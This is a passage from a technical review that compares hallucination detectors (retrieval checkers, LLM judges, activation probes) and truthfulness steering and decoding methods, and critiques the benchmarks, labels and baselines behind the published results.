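*The Geometry of Truth* (2025) lists several weaknesses of the search step, including gaps in the document collection and facts that change over time. An empty search is especially hard to interpret, because searches for an invented claim and for a true but obscure one can both return nothing. Outdated pages can also cause the system to flag correct answers. In an example from *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026), a model gives the Bank of Canada's policy rate as 4.25%, and the system flags the answer because it retrieves a rate of 5.00%.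 That flag would be a mistake if the retrieved page dated from before a rate cut and the model's answer was current.

The judge can also make mistakes when the evidence is good, for instance by accepting a passage that mentions the right people but doesn't support the claim. Small error rates add up across claims. If a judge is right about 95% of claims and its mistakes are independent, an answer with 20 true claims has a 64% chance of having at least one wrongly flagged. A more lenient rule, such as accepting an answer when three quarters of its sentences have support, avoids many of these false flags but can pass an answer with one serious error, such as a wrong drug dose.

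The usual argument for a probe is that checking an answer against retrieved text takes more work. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* that one sentence can yield tens of claims, each of which needs several searches and model calls. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025) adds that retrieval-based checkers need a search component and a knowledge base built for each use.

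### Web evidence on 300 questions

In the 2025 conference paper *Knowledge-Grounded Detection of Factual Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Ceccarelli, Raganato and Viviani measured how much web evidence improves two text-only detectors. They took 100 questions from each of three datasets (FactAlign, FactBench and FELM), and each question came with an answer already labelled true or false. They gathered evidence by searching Google for each question rather than for each claim.

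One detector, a Llama-3.2-3B judge, classified the answer after receiving one, five or ten solved examples. The other, SelfCheckGPT, compares the answer with five new samples. In the version with evidence, the model received the retrieved text before generating those samples. The table gives accuracy without evidence and then with it. Guessing would be about 50% accurate.

| Detector | FactAlign | FactBench | FELM |
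|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, similarity of meaning | 59 → 61 | 61 → 60 | 56 → 59 |
| SelfCheckGPT, contradiction classifier | 67 → 67 | 64 → 69 | 67 → 71 |
| SelfCheckGPT, model compares samples | 62 → 65 | 57 → 63 | 69 → 68 |
| Judge, one example | 50 → 54 | 62 → 62 | 62 → 63 |
| Judge, five examples | 57 → 55 | 53 → 64 | 56 → 59 |
| Judge, ten examples | 55 → 59 | 59 → 65 | 59 → 62 |

Evidence raised accuracy in 13 of the 18 comparisons and lowered it in three, for an average gain of 2.8 points. With 100 answers per dataset, a single score near 65% has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the overall trend is more informative than any one score.

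The search was weak because it used only the first result and some sites blocked automated access. Ceccarelli and colleagues suggest that these limits explain the declines, and they call retrieval quality critical in their abstract. However, they didn't vary the search or report how often the retrieved page contained the relevant fact. The study therefore shows a small benefit from poor retrieval but doesn't measure how much better retrieval would help.

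The paper also doesn't show whether web checking works better or worse than probes. Its abstract mentions uncertainty-based methods, but its results include no detector that uses activations or token probabilities.

*Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares detectors that use a model's internal signals with checkers that search for evidence. Its framework, UniFact, records those signals while a model generates new answers to factual questions, and both approaches then score the same answers. Neither was best across all models and tasks. They caught partly different errors, and simple combinations of the two consistently beat either alone, so a probe that performs worse than a search-based checker may still improve it.

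### A judge that reads the supplied passage

When the prompt already contains a passage, a system can check whether an answer is faithful to it without another search. In *SIRIN*, Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues (2026) compared probes, judges and uncertainty scores on this task. One test used SQuAD 2.0, a set of reading questions, some of which can't be answered from the passage. Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, wrote the answers, and the probes read its activations.

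| Detector on SQuAD 2.0 | Labelled answers for training | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B as judge | No | 0.636 |
| Best uncertainty scores, combined | To combine the scores | 0.690 |
| Best probe on Qwen3-4B | Yes | 0.784 |
| GPT-5.4-mini as judge | No | 0.846 |
| Qwen3-4B as judge, fine-tuned | Yes | 0.870 |

Four of these rows use the same 4-billion-parameter model. Asking it for a verdict worked poorly, and a probe on its activations did much better. But when Parchiev and colleagues fine-tuned the model as a judge on labelled answers, it beat the probe by 0.086. A probe's lead over an untrained judge can therefore come from training on labels rather than from information that only activations contain.

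Qwen3-4B was better at judging passages than finished answers. Without training, it scored 0.924 at deciding whether a passage could answer a question, compared with 0.879 for the best probe. It may have done worse on finished answers partly because it had generated them itself.

As a judge, GPT-5.4-mini beat the best probe by 0.062 without needing labelled answers. Parchiev and colleagues don't explain how they labelled the SQuAD answers. If a related model supplied the labels, GPT-5.4-mini may have scored higher because the two models judge answers similarly.

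The fine-tuned judge's lead almost disappeared when detectors had to mark the unsupported part of an answer. On PsiloQA, a dataset with marked errors, the best probe had a character-level AUROC of 0.760, and the fine-tuned judge had 0.758. The judge did slightly better on F1, at 74.8 against 73.2. GPT-5.4-mini had an AUROC of only 0.638, so a judge that works well on whole answers may be poor at locating errors.

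### When the probe reads a different model

Parchiev and colleagues also ran tests on RAGTruth, keeping its three tasks separate so that recognising the task could not raise the scores. The fine-tuned judge beat the best probe by 0.055 to 0.090. But the activations of the six older models that wrote the responses were unavailable, so the researchers fed the finished responses to Qwen3-4B and trained probes on its activations instead.

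This may understate how well a probe could work on the model that wrote the answer. Any sign of uncertainty that arose while that model was generating a name or date is lost unless it also affected the text. Parchiev and colleagues left uncertainty scores out of the RAGTruth test because one model's confidence is a poor guide to another's.

A good score here applies to Qwen3-4B only as a reader, so the probe and the fine-tuned judge are in effect two ways of using one model. Such a reader can still be useful. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) notes that hallucination detectors can check claims from any source, whereas sampling methods are unsuitable without the original prompt and full response.

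The mismatch probably doesn't explain most of the judge's lead on RAGTruth, because the lead was similar on SQuAD 2.0, where the probe read the model that wrote the answers. Another experiment in SIRIN also suggests this. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B answered questions about long chat histories using three memory systems, which store notes and retrieve them later. Either probes on that model or GPT-5.4-mini decided whether the retrieved notes were sufficient and whether the answer was faithful to them. The system declined to answer the riskiest questions.

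With LightMem, one of the memory systems, accuracy on the answered questions rose from 50.2% to 55.3% with probes and 64.5% with the judge, and both versions declined 36.4% of questions. The judge was also more accurate on Mem0, at 51.0% to the probe's 46.9%, though it declined slightly more questions. On SimpleMem, when each detector checked only faithfulness and declined 20% of questions, the probe was more accurate, at 71.7% to the judge's 68.8%. Reading the writer's activations therefore gave the probe an advantage only in some tests.

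### The judges that RAGLens beat

Xiong, He and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, report that an internal detector called RAGLens beats a range of judges. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any token. For each feature, RAGLens takes the highest value anywhere in the answer. It keeps the 1,000 features that tell it most about the training labels, and predicts the probability p of a hallucination from

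log( p / (1 − p) ) = β₀ + Σ f_j(z_j),

where z_j is the highest value of feature j, f_j is a learned curve and β₀ is a constant. Because the contributions simply add up, a user can see which features raised the risk and where in the answer they were active.

On RAGTruth responses from Llama-2-7B, RAGLens had an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.746 for ReDeEP and 0.729 for RAGAS, the best prompt-based method with a reported AUROC. On responses from Llama-2-13B, RAGLens scored 0.896 and the best prompt-based method scored 0.850.

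Those competing methods mostly relied on Llama-2 models from 2023. When Xiong and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B and 13B to reason step by step and give a verdict, AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.57 across datasets and tasks, which is close to guessing. They also tested a fine-tuned judge based on Llama-2-13B. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on hallucinated and faithful answers) was 0.635 on Llama-2-7B's responses, compared with 0.758 for RAGLens.

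The RAGTruth results from SIRIN give some idea of how RAGLens would compare with stronger judges. In this table, RAGLens reads Llama-2-7B.

| Detector, AUROC on RAGTruth | Question answering | Summaries | Business descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B as judge, untrained | 0.485 | 0.492 | 0.495 |
| Qwen3-4B as judge, untrained | 0.761 | 0.642 | 0.790 |
| Best SIRIN probe | 0.880 | 0.828 | 0.853 |
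| RAGLens | 0.884 | 0.819 | 0.845 |
| GPT-5.4-mini as judge, untrained | 0.888 | 0.820 | 0.868 |
| Qwen3-4B as judge, fine-tuned | 0.935 | 0.918 | 0.934 |

The numbers come from two papers whose test samples may differ, so gaps of a point or two mean little. RAGLens therefore performs about as well as GPT-5.4-mini without fine-tuning. It scores 5 to 10 points below the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B judge, a gap that is harder to explain by differences in the samples.

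Xiong and colleagues conclude that models "know more than they tell". Their results support this for Llama-2, whose activations predicted unfaithfulness far better than its verdicts did. The SIRIN results suggest that training can close this gap by improving a model's verdicts.

RAGLens appears to use the source passage, whereas answer-only tests have cast doubt on whether other probes do. Xiong and colleagues took a summary that gave a date as January 1, 2021, although its source did not mention the year. A feature linked to unsupported numbers was strongly active in that summary. Its activity dropped when they added 2021 to the source but stayed high when they added 2023 instead. They studied one feature on a few selected examples, so the result shows that the detector can work this way but not how often it does.

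Like other trained detectors, RAGLens can fail on new data. The Llama-2-7B version scored 0.881 on RAGTruth when trained on it, but 0.533 when trained on AggreFact, a set of news summaries. A fine-tuned judge may have the same problem. Parchiev and colleagues warn that the performance of both their trained judges and their probes depends on how well the training data match the new setting.

Strong judges also give different results. Xiong and colleagues used GPT-4o, o3 and Llama-3.3-70B only to measure whether warnings from RAGLens helped a model revise its answers. On the same 450 unrevised answers, GPT-4o found hallucinations in 37.8%, Llama-3.3-70B in 43.8% and o3 in 64.4%. Some of this gap may come from differences in strictness, which wouldn't affect AUROC but would change how many answers a working system flags.

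### CORTEX has no judge among its baselines

Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, tried to find the individual tokens that a passage does not support. An open model reads the answer twice, once with the retrieved documents and once without. For each answer token i, CORTEX computes the change in activations,

Δh_i = h_i(with documents) − h_i(without documents).

CORTEX relies on the idea that documents should change the representation of a supported token more coherently than that of an invented one. A later token may depend on the documents only through earlier parts of the answer, so CORTEX also subtracts an attention-weighted average of the earlier tokens' changes. A small classifier uses both quantities, and a smoothing step makes neighbouring tokens likely to receive the same label.

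On question answering in RAGTruth, CORTEX had a token-level AUROC of 0.924 to 0.937 across three open models, compared with 0.888 to 0.908 for RAGLens. Much of this lead came from smoothing the scores. When Furumai and colleagues smoothed the RAGLens scores too, RAGLens had a slightly higher AUROC than CORTEX on two of the three models. CORTEX still had higher average precision, which gives more weight to finding the rare hallucinated tokens without many false alarms.

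For whole answers, CORTEX and RAGLens performed about equally well, each with the higher AUROC in three of six comparisons. The paper's five baselines are token probability and four detectors based on internal signals, so it provides no evidence of a gain over judges.

A judge would be an especially relevant baseline for CORTEX, which Furumai and colleagues designed to check answers from commercial models whose activations are unavailable. CORTEX instead uses the activations of a separate open model that reads each answer twice, and a user could fine-tune that same model as a judge. CORTEX may still locate errors better, but showing this would require comparing it with a judge trained on the same marked passages.

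### Labels that share evidence with a detector

A search-based checker can look more accurate than it is when a search-assisted grader supplied the labels. Both may find the same misleading page or miss the same obscure source. If they make the same error as a result, the benchmark counts the checker's mistake as correct.

Labels made by searching the web could favor a search-based checker over a probe. Obeso and colleagues trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes. To label the training and test data, Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each item and marked it as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The researchers counted the last two groups as hallucinated, so a true fact that the search could not confirm would be labeled "hallucinated". A search-based checker that also found nothing would be credited for flagging that fact, while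 a probe that correctly treated it as true would be marked wrong.

Obeso and colleagues checked their labels in two ways. A person agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 items. In a test on Wikipedia passages with planted errors, the labeling process caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items.

Suppose those rates apply to 1,000 items, of which 200 are false. The grader would flag about 161 false items and 126 true ones. A checker that copied the grader's verdicts would have an AUROC of 1.00 against the grader's labels, but only 0.82 against the truth. A perfect detector would score 0.75 against the labels. A real checker would not copy the grader exactly, but the more evidence it shared with the grader, the more its score would be inflated.

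For long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, Obeso and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.87 for a linear probe and 0.71 for semantic entropy. They list no search-based checker among their baselines. Scoring one on the same labels would have favoured the checker, so a fair test would need independent labels. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) trains its probes on the same annotations, so any labelling errors carry over.

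Flawed labels can also inflate a trained probe's score, because the probe may learn to reproduce the grader's errors. SIRIN's main SimpleMem experiment measured the rate of unfaithful answers with the same kind of label used to train the probe. For the other two memory systems, Parchiev and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 grade faithfulness independently. On LightMem, checking faithfulness with the probe reduced the share of unfaithful answers from 33.1% to 26.1%, and checking with the judge reduced it to 22.1%.

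Checking answers against the same kind of evidence used to label them doesn't always produce a visible advantage. FactAlign's labels come from checking facts against Wikipedia, yet in experiments by Ceccarelli and colleagues, web evidence helped by an average of only 1.8 points on FactAlign, compared with 4.5 on FactBench and 2.2 on FELM. The first Google result may often have differed from the Wikipedia text used for the labels, and the samples were small.

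To assess faithfulness, a judge should read the same passage as the annotator, because that passage defines the correct verdict. But a judge has an unfair advantage if it or a closely related model supplied the labels. This would apply to a GPT-4o judge on HalluRAG, the second dataset in the CORTEX experiments, because GPT-4o labelled it.

For factuality, Su and colleagues reduce the overlap by giving the grader validated answers and reference evidence that the search-based checkers do not receive. The checkers must search a separate collection, such as Wikipedia. Human annotators agreed with 97.4% of the grader's hallucination labels and 99.0% of its other labels. A checker may still find the page behind the reference answer, but its score no longer depends on matching another system's search results.

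## Steering and decoding changes, and the baselines they were tested against

Steering and decoding changes alter the model's computation to try to produce a true answer without new documents, whereas probes and judges only detect false ones. Of six studies of steering and decoding from 2023 to 2026, five compared their method with others of the same kind, and two also tried a better prompt. None of the six reports a separate run with retrieval or a vote over repeated samples.

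### From a signal to a different answer

Steering adds a direction v, usually derived from labelled answers, to an activation h while the model writes. With strength α, the activation becomes

h′ = h + αv,

and the later layers continue from h′. Their output changes, so the probabilities of the next token change, and the answer may change too.

The system adds the same vector v for every question, so v cannot contain the answers. v can change "Seattle" to "Olympia" in one answer and correct a date in the next only by making the later layers rely more on facts the model has stored. It can more easily favour words that suit any question, such as "I have no comment", so a steered model may become more truthful mainly by answering fewer questions.

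Decoding changes leave h alone and rescore the candidate tokens. Huang gives a general form that covers many of them:

s(w) = a log p₊(w) − b log p₋(w).

Here p₊(w) is the preferred prediction for token w, p₋(w) is a reference prediction, and a and b are weights. DoLa sets both weights to 1 and takes p₊ from the final layer and p₋ from an earlier one. Context-aware decoding compares the model's predictions with and without a retrieved passage and favours tokens that the passage made more likely. If the passage gives a wrong date, that date may be boosted the most. Because the prompt already contains the passage, the right baseline is ordinary decoding with the same passage.

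### Inference-time intervention and a better prompt

Li and colleagues steered LLaMA-7B at 48 of its 1,024 attention heads. In their main test of different directions, they took the directions from one half of TruthfulQA and tested on the other, then swapped the halves. Steering along the difference between the average activations on true and false answers raised the score for true and informative answers from 30.5% to 42.3%. A random direction, at its own best strength, reached 31.2%, so merely disturbing the model explains almost none of the gain. The direction given by the probe's weights reached only 34.8%.

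Steering also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Its next-token loss on web pages rose from 2.16 to 2.41, which means it gave the actual next token about 22% less probability, as a geometric average.

Li and colleagues motivated the method by noting that probes classified answers about 40 percentage points more accurately than the model answered questions. This gap overstates how much knowledge the model fails to use, because judging whether a supplied answer is true is easier than producing one, and random guessing would already classify about half of the answers correctly.

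The experiments also compared steering with few-shot prompting, which places solved examples in the prompt, and fine-tuning, which updates the model's weights. Both could use the same 5% of the TruthfulQA questions as steering.

| LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA | True and informative | True |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 30.5% | 31.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 36.1% | 47.1% |
| Steering | 43.5% | 49.1% |
| Few-shot prompting | 49.5% | 49.5% |
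| Few-shot prompting and steering | 51.4% | 53.5% |

The prompt alone beat steering alone by 6 points, without directly changing the activations. Adding steering gained 13.0 points on the unmodified model but only 1.9 on the prompted one, and the second figure matters more to anyone who can write a prompt. On the benchmark's multiple-choice version, adding steering to the prompt left accuracy at 32.5%.

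Steering helped more on Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, where the score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. Li and colleagues report no few-shot run for Alpaca, so few-shot prompting alone might have produced part of that gain. On Vicuna, which was also trained to follow instructions, the score rose from 51.5% to 74.0%, but the text-modelling loss also rose from 2.63 to 3.36.

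The gains were smaller on other benchmarks. With settings learned on TruthfulQA, accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA. These were closed-book tests in which the model only had to choose the true answer over a false one written by GPT-4. They don't show how many wrong answers steering would correct when the model writes its own answers.

### DoLa and the questions it stopped declining

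In the experiments by Chuang and colleagues described earlier, DoLa raised the share of LLaMA-33B's answers that were both true and informative but lowered the share that were true, because the model declined far fewer questions.

The published percentages allow a rough estimate of accuracy on the questions the model answered, if we assume that the grader counted every declined question as true. Out of 100 questions, the unmodified model answered 61.9 and got 24.4 right, or 39% of those it answered. With DoLa, it answered 91.8 and got 48.2 right, or 53%. DoLa therefore seems to have made the model's answers more accurate, as well as more numerous. But the two versions answered different sets of questions, so confirming this would require a test in which both answer the same share.

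Contrastive decoding, one of DoLa's baselines, pushed the model the other way. It takes p₊ from a large model and p₋ from a small one, here LLaMA-7B. With it, LLaMA-33B declined 62.7% of the questions, and 81.5% of its responses counted as true. By the same estimate, it was right on 50% of the questions it answered. Contrastive decoding ranks first on truthfulness alone, and DoLa ranks last, behind the unmodified model. On answers that are both true and informative, DoLa ranks first with 49.1%, followed by contrastive decoding with 36.7% and the unmodified model with 31.7%.

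Chuang and colleagues also list inference-time intervention as a baseline for LLaMA-7B, where it scores 43.5% and DoLa scores 40.8%. The 43.5% matches the figure published by Li and colleagues, whose unmodified model scored 30.5%. In the DoLa experiments, the same unmodified model scored 26.9%. Inference-time intervention therefore has the higher final score, but DoLa has the larger gain over its starting score, at 13.9 points to 13.0. Both gaps between the methods are smaller than the 3.6-point gap between the two unmodified scores, which reflects a difference in set-up.

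DoLa's gains were much smaller on FACTOR, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to the true continuation of a passage than to false ones. Across four model sizes and two types of text, accuracy rose by 0.2 to 3.7 points.

### Why these gains cannot be ranked against retrieval

Huang sets both results beside one for retrieval. FreshPrompt, which puts search results in the prompt, raised GPT-4's accuracy on FreshQA by 47.0 points. The gains were 11.8 points for inference-time intervention and 17.4 for DoLa. Huang warns against ranking the three approaches by the sizes of these gains.

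The gain from search on FreshQA doesn't predict its gain on TruthfulQA, because the two benchmarks ask different kinds of questions. FreshQA includes many facts that changed after the model's training, so a search can supply what the model lacks. TruthfulQA asks about popular misconceptions, and a model has often seen both the misconception and its correction, so steering can more often draw on knowledge the model already has. A search could return either a page that debunks the misconception or one that repeats it.

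The models differ too. GPT-4 is much better at reading search results than the LLaMA models of the same year, so search might have helped LLaMA less. Outside researchers could not have steered GPT-4, because OpenAI does not give them access to its activations.

The retrieval result also depends heavily on the grading and on how much evidence is in the prompt. The gain of 47.0 points is under strict grading, which requires every claim in an answer to be correct. Under relaxed grading, which accepts a correct main answer despite some errors elsewhere, the gain is 31.4 points. The 15.6-point difference is larger than the whole gain from inference-time intervention. Strict accuracy was also 9.2 points higher with five pieces of evidence in the prompt than with one.

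### CASAL and the effect of declining

Some steering methods aim to make a model decline questions it cannot answer. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) propose CASAL, which trains this behaviour into the model's weights so that the model does not need a steering vector when it answers. They report about 30% to 40% less hallucination on short factual questions.

CASAL samples ten answers to each training question. It labels the question known if at least seven answers are correct and unknown if at least seven are wrong. It then computes the difference between the two groups' average activations at the last token of the question. To get target activations that are further apart, it adds this difference to the activations for unknown questions and subtracts it from those for known questions. It then trains part of one layer to produce these targets.

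The paper defines the hallucination rate as the share of unknown questions that the model tries to answer, so the whole reduction comes from the model declining to answer more of them. A model that learned the correct answer to an unknown question and gave it would still count as hallucinating.

The important question is how many correct answers the model loses. Yang and colleagues trained on one part of TriviaQA and tested on another, and did the same with PopQA.

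| Test set and model | Unknown questions attempted | Known questions declined | Accuracy on known questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, unmodified | 50.7% | 7.9% | 95.8% |
| TriviaQA, CASAL | 32.4% | 11.7% | 90.1% |
| PopQA, unmodified | 74.4% | 18.2% | 91.1% |
| PopQA, CASAL | 23.4% | 19.1% | 84.3% |

The accuracy column probably leaves out declined questions, because the last two columns add up to more than 100% for the unmodified models. If so, correct answers per 100 known questions fell from about 88 to 80 on TriviaQA and from 75 to 68 on PopQA. In return, the model made 18 fewer guesses per 100 unknown questions on TriviaQA and 51 fewer on PopQA, so the trade is much better on PopQA. Another table in the paper has the same starting values for TriviaQA but shows almost no loss on known questions, perhaps because the training questions in that experiment were closer to the test questions.

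The paper's most striking result is less certain, because its starting figure may be a copying error. The paper reports that training with CASAL on TriviaQA cut the hallucination rate on EntityQA, another set of factual questions, from 50.7% to 11.7%. But the unmodified model's hallucination rate and accuracy on EntityQA, 50.74% and 95.82%, are identical to its values on the TriviaQA test questions. Elsewhere the paper gives the unmodified model's accuracy on EntityQA as 88.59%.

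Yang and colleagues compared CASAL with three ways of fine-tuning the model to decline to answer. On the TriviaQA test questions, the fine-tuned models had hallucination rates of 33.1% to 35.4%, only slightly above CASAL's 32.4%. CASAL had a clearer advantage in training efficiency, matching the fine-tuned models with 640 training examples instead of 12,800 and using about a thirtieth of the training computation per token. Contrastive activation addition, a standard steering method, reduced hallucination about as much as CASAL but lowered accuracy on known questions more.

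These comparisons leave out a natural baseline: sampling ten answers to each new question, as CASAL does to get its training labels, and declining to answer when they disagree. This would take far more compute per question than CASAL. CASAL might also catch errors that sampling misses, because its training treats a question as unknown even when the model gives the same wrong answer ten times. Testing both methods could show whether it does.

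### Steering only after a probe flags a problem

Inference-time intervention changes every answer, including those that were already right. Cheng, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Steering When Necessary*, use a probe to decide when to steer and how strongly. After each token, probes on 24 attention heads estimate the probability p that the answer is going wrong. If p exceeds a threshold β, the system deletes the last ten tokens and writes them again with steering. The strength is

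r = αp if p > β, and r = 0 otherwise.

The researchers tested the method on TruthfulQA with LLaMA2-7B-chat. The last column multiplies the first two.

| Method | True | Informative | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 66.8% | 99.5% | 66.5% |
| Inference-time intervention | 94.5% | 80.6% | 76.1% |
| Steering with backtracking | 93.9% | 85.8% | 80.6% |

Truthfulness rose by 27 points, but the share of uninformative answers also rose, from 0.5% to about 14%. Even if all of those uninformative answers counted as true, 79.7% of answers were both true and informative, compared with at most 66.8% for the unmodified model. So if the automatic graders were right, the method raised the share of answers that were both true and informative by roughly 13 points or more.

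This product differs from the measure in the DoLa paper, which counts answers that are both true and informative. Multiplying DoLa's two percentages for LLaMA-33B would give a rise from 43.1% to 52.1%, a gain of 9.0 points instead of the 17.4 under the paper's own measure. Papers often give both measures the same name, so comparing gains across papers could mislead a reader.

Cheng and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time. Without backtracking, the score on written answers fell to 62.1%, below the unmodified model, so steering that starts only after an error has appeared seems to do more harm than good. Replacing the adaptive strength with a fixed one raised the score to 82.1% but lowered the multiple-choice results. Most of the benefit on written answers therefore depends on backtracking, and the adaptive strength contributes nothing to it.

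Generating the text a second time might help even without steering. The published comparison doesn't include a run that would test this, in which the system deletes the same ten tokens and samples a new continuation from the unmodified model. All six rival methods are steering methods, and three of them scored below the unmodified model. The comparison also omits few-shot prompting, which had beaten steering in the experiments by Li and colleagues.

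### A probe direction that corrected nothing

Roy and colleagues tested whether a direction that detects hallucination can also be used to correct it. Steering along that direction corrected no wrong answers in any of 42 combinations of model and steering strength. Their largest model got about 180 of the 500 trivia questions wrong, and since steering corrected none of them, the true correction rate for that model is probably below 2%.

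Simhi and colleagues, by contrast, corrected about 5% of errors or more in every group they steered, using models of similar size and trivia questions from the same source. Chance therefore probably doesn't explain Roy and colleagues' rate of zero, and the type of intervention is a better explanation. Simhi and colleagues followed the design of Li and colleagues, who moved the output of 48 attention heads by 15 to 20 standard deviations at every token. Roy and colleagues changed one layer by at most 3 standard deviations, at a single position just before the first answer token. These standard deviations are for different activations, so they aren't directly comparable, but Roy and colleagues' intervention is clearly narrower.

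Roy and colleagues also tried steering at the final layer, but this corrected nothing either. An edit at one position can affect later tokens only through what the remaining layers store. No layers remain after the final one, so the edit could directly change only the first token of the answer.

They acknowledge that their experiments cannot show why the intervention failed. The direction may accompany hallucination without causing it, or a better-designed intervention along the same direction might have worked.

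Roy and colleagues repeated the experiment with randomly sampled answers and again report no corrections. This zero is also hard to explain because resampling the unmodified model would normally correct a few wrong answers by chance. The paper doesn't report how often steering changed an answer, or how many correct answers it made wrong. If the steered text was mostly broken, or the edit never reached the output, the result would be weak evidence about the steering direction. A second sample without steering would have helped to detect such a fault.

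### TRACESTEER and a test set of about 122 questions

Most language models write from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks, predicts all of them at once, keeps the predictions with the highest confidence and repeats the process until none is left. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACESTEER*, designed a steering method for such models. At step t it computes

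H′ = H + γΔH,

where H holds the activations for the whole response. One small network computes the vector ΔH from H and from the model's draft answer at the previous step. Another sets the strength γ from the step number and the uncertainty of that draft. Both networks learn from questions with correct written answers, while the language model's own weights stay fixed.

On TruthfulQA, the product of truthfulness and informativeness rose from 40.3% to 51.3% for LLaDA-8B and from 34.7% to 48.7% for Dream-7B. The baselines were few-shot prompting, a decoding method called OSCAR and two steering methods. The best of them reached 43.4% on LLaDA and 40.4% on Dream.

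The test set was probably small, because the percentages of true answers for the unmodified models and for TRACESTEER all correspond to whole numbers out of 122, about 15% of TruthfulQA. If so, true answers rose from 60 to 70 for LLaDA and from 60 to 71 for Dream. Each percentage has a margin of error of about 9 points, as large as the gain in truthfulness. Chance is a less likely explanation because both models improved by a similar amount, but the ranking of the rival methods is uncertain.

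The gains on other benchmarks are suspiciously large. On questions from MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, LLaDA's accuracy rose from 63.9% to 95.1%. Few-shot prompting alone raised it to 85.2%. An 8-billion-parameter model is unlikely to have stored that much unused knowledge, so much of the gain may come from handling the question format better.

Zhang and colleagues describe retrieval as effective but costly to maintain and unsuited to some settings, but they don't report a separate retrieval run that would let readers weigh that cost. The main results also omit fine-tuning, which is a relevant baseline because TRACESTEER needs correct written answers for training, and the same answers could be used to fine-tune the model directly.

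### Which baselines the six studies ran

The table covers each paper's main experiments on changing answers. It leaves out baselines that only detect errors, such as the output probabilities in the study by Roy and colleagues.

| Method | Prompting | Repeated sampling | Retrieval | Other steering or decoding | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference-time intervention | Few-shot | No | No | Random and alternative directions | Yes |
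| DoLa | No | No | No | Contrastive decoding, inference-time intervention | No |
| CASAL | No | No | No | Contrastive activation addition | Three types |
| Steering with backtracking | No | No | No | Six steering methods | No |
| Probe-direction steering, seven models | No | No | No | No | No |
| TRACESTEER | Few-shot | No | No separate run | OSCAR, two steering methods | No |

The two studies that tried prompting reached opposite results. Few-shot examples raised LLaMA-7B's score by 19 points but lowered the scores of the two diffusion models by 4 to 6 points. The difference may come from the models, the choice of examples or the grading. Because results vary this much, one poorly performing prompt is not enough to rule out prompting as a competitive baseline.

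A retrieval baseline would sometimes have needed little extra work. Li and colleagues used Natural Questions closed-book, but the dataset includes the Wikipedia pages that support its answers. They could have done the verified-passage run described earlier by putting the right page in the prompt, without a search engine.

A limited search found no confirmed examples of studies that ran steering and retrieval separately on the same questions, though some may exist. Two candidates are *TASK Memory* (2026), whose subtitle contrasts activation steering and knowledge editing with text-only memory, and *Retrieval-augmented Decoding for Improving Truthfulness in Open-ended Generation* (2025), which uses retrieval when choosing tokens.

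### Two precedents for using the prompt as a baseline

Research on steering for other purposes has already had to face this comparison. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested whether various methods could make a model bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers. They worked with two Gemma-2 models and sampled 500 concepts for each layer they tested. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on three qualities: whether it contained the concept (c), whether it still addressed the instruction (i) and whether it was fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

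3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

which counts as 0 if any rating is 0. An answer that mentions the bridge constantly but ignores the question therefore scores nothing. To keep the comparison fair, Wu and colleagues chose each method's strength on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

Prompting beat every steering method, and fine-tuning came second. Features from sparse autoencoders, the networks that RAGLens uses to detect hallucinations, did poorly at both steering and detecting concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that this result was unfair to sparse autoencoders. When they selected and labelled the features with a supervised procedure, steering came close to LoRA, an efficient form of fine-tuning. This narrows the gap but doesn't put steering ahead of prompting.

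AxBench does not measure factual accuracy, and its task suits prompting because a prompt can ask directly for a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Asking a model to be correct gives it no new information, so steering might do relatively better on factual errors, particularly where the model has the knowledge but the prompt doesn't bring it out. Still, the AxBench result makes it hard to justify omitting a prompting baseline.

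The second precedent comes from knowledge editing, which changes a model so that it treats a new fact as true. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) tests whether an edit also updates the facts that depend on it. For example, if Lindqvist replaces Okafor as director of an institute, the answer to "Where was the institute's director born?" should change too. Prominent editing methods often failed such questions in the paper's benchmark, RippleEdits.

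A simple in-context method, which puts the new fact in the model's prompt, achieved the best results on RippleEdits. Models used the fact more consistently this way than when researchers had edited it into them. The prompt is close to what a perfect search would provide, so the experiment partly substitutes for the missing comparison between steering and retrieval. However, it covers methods that install a new fact, while steering is meant to bring out one the model already has. The benchmark also tests only one edit at a time and follows its effects for at most two steps.

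## Internal signals that decide when to retrieve

Internal methods and retrieval can also work together. In adaptive retrieval, the system uses a signal to estimate whether the model can answer correctly without searching, and searches only if it probably can't. Skipping a search saves time and can avoid the errors that poor passages cause. Internal signals compete with other ways of deciding which questions need a search.

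### The loop and its baselines

For each question x, the system computes an uncertainty score u(x), for example from a probe or from the token probabilities of a trial answer. It then follows a rule that *RetrievalQA* (2024) writes in roughly this form:

answer = model(x, passages) if u(x) ≥ t, and model(x) otherwise.

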